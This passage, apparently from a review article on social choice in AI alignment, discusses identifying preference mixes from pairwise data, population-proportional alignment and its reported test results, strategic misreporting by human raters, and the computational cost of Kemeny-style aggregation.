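In the first population, choosing yes-no gives everyone one of the two answers they want, while yes-yes gives half of them both and the other half neither. In the second population, the effects are reversed. But both populations are split 50–50 on each issue, and each opinion in Qiu's sample covers only one issue and does not identify the person, so no mechanism can distinguish the two populations, no matter how many opinions it receives.

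Asking each person about both issues, and recording which answers came from the same person, would distinguish the populations. Halpern and colleagues report a related result for RLHF, that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two replies from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population. Collecting several labels from each person is an inefficient way to estimate average opinion, but it shows which views the same people tend to hold.

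Halpern and colleagues also list ways for a system to reflect disagreement in its answers. It could present several answers, write a consensus statement, let users choose a model that matches their views, or sample from several models that represent different viewpoints. Qiu's framework can represent tailored answers by making the user part of the issue, as with nurses and other users in the dosage example. It cannot represent random sampling, because a profile contains one fixed ordering for each issue.

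### Population-proportional alignment

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make such randomness central in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. They want a model to give each reply with a probability that reflects the share of people who rank it first. If 60% prefer one reply and 40% another, the model should give the first about 60% of the time and the second about 40%. By Qiu's measure, this is worse than always giving the majority's reply, because expected agreement falls from 0.6 to 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. But the minority gets its preferred reply 40% of the time instead of never.

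Choosing a random person and following their first choice would achieve exact proportionality. Pairwise data don't show first choices, so Kim and colleagues estimate an upper limit on the share of people who rank each reply first. That share cannot exceed the share who prefer the reply to its strongest rival. They then scale the limits to add up to one.

For Qiu's population, the limits are 2/9 for u, 3/9 for v and 4/9 for w. They already add up to one and match the first-choice shares. The method is less successful when half the population ranks u over v over w and the other half ranks w over v over u. Each limit is then one half, so each reply gets a probability of one third, including v, which nobody ranks first.

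Kim and colleagues set four conditions, and prove that their method meets them:

- Monotonicity: a reply's probability never falls because people rank it higher.
- Pareto efficiency: the model favours a reply that everyone prefers to another.
- Population-proportional alignment: each reply's probability is at least α times the share of people who rank it first. An α of 1 means exact proportionality.
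- Population-bounded manipulability: the size of a group limits how far it can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting its preferences.

The value of α can vary with the population. For M replies, no method that uses only pairwise data can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population. The third condition also conflicts with always choosing a reply that beats every other reply by majority, because replies that other people rank first would then have zero probability. Kim and colleagues therefore include a setting that moves their method gradually from proportionality towards majority rule.

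They tested the method on film recommendations, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, and on a language model with 3 billion parameters. The language model tests used 1,000 simulated people with favourite colours, and comparisons in which GPT-4.1 stood in for groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. The win rate in the table is the probability that a random person prefers the method's choice to a baseline (a random film or the original model's reply). The conventional method was RLHF in the film test and, in the language model tests, direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

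| Test | Proportional: win rate | Proportional: α | Conventional: win rate | Conventional: α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.599 | 0.487 | 0.778 | 0 |
| Colours | 0.616 | 0.088 | 0.857 | 0.000 |
| Expertise | 0.761 | 0.143 | 0.770 | 0.132 |
| Style | 0.840 | 0.501 | 0.848 | 0.379 |

The film and colour tests show a clear trade-off between popularity and proportionality. But an α of 0.088 means at least one colour appeared less than a tenth as often as its support warranted, so the language model was still far from proportional. The small difference in the expertise test is hard to interpret because GPT-4.1 also classified the replies, which added noise. Kim and colleagues call their findings initial evidence that the method can scale.

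Proportionality is also a questionable goal for some decisions. In the dosage example, 40% of people would let the assistant give drug dosages to users who are not nurses. A proportional assistant would give these users dosages in a random 40% of conversations, and few people on either side would want a safety rule that worked that way.

### Strategic raters and computation

Qiu considers incentive compatibility and computational tractability important but does not study them in the paper. Incentive compatibility means that people do best by reporting their opinions honestly. Qiu's results assume honest reporting, but the Borda rule gives people reasons to misreport. In the earlier points example, B beat A by seven points to six. If the three voters who rank A first pretend to like B least, A wins with six points to C's five and B's four. An and Du note that RLHF raters who understand how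 training combines their answers have the same kind of incentive.

Links between issues can reward dishonesty even when every question is yes/no. The assistant in the earlier example must give dosages to everyone or to no one. Someone who wants nurses to get them, but cares more about withholding them from other users, should answer no when asked about nurses, because an honest yes would count in favour of giving dosages to everyone.

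Some rules remove these incentives under particular assumptions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that honesty is the best strategy if the system follows a randomly chosen person, or if it combines separate votes on the questions it will face. The proof assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of the replies. Kim and colleagues' method only limits what a group can achieve by lying. A group with 20% of the population can never raise its favourite reply's probability above 60%, though this bound is loose. In the film test, lying increased a favourite's probability by 0.061 on average under RLHF, and by less than 0.001 under a version of their method that leaned slightly towards majority rule.

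Qiu's mechanisms are hard to compute because they must find the best profile in the whole candidate space. Three replies can be ranked in six ways, but 20 can be ranked in about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, and no known method finds the Kemeny ranking efficiently in general. Developers instead adjust a model's parameters in small steps to reduce a smooth measure of error, which the Bradley–Terry model provides. An and colleagues designed smooth alternatives to this measure that approximate the Kemeny and Copeland rules, so a developer could train a reward model towards something closer to Qiu's majority vote. They tested these alternatives only on synthetic preferences.
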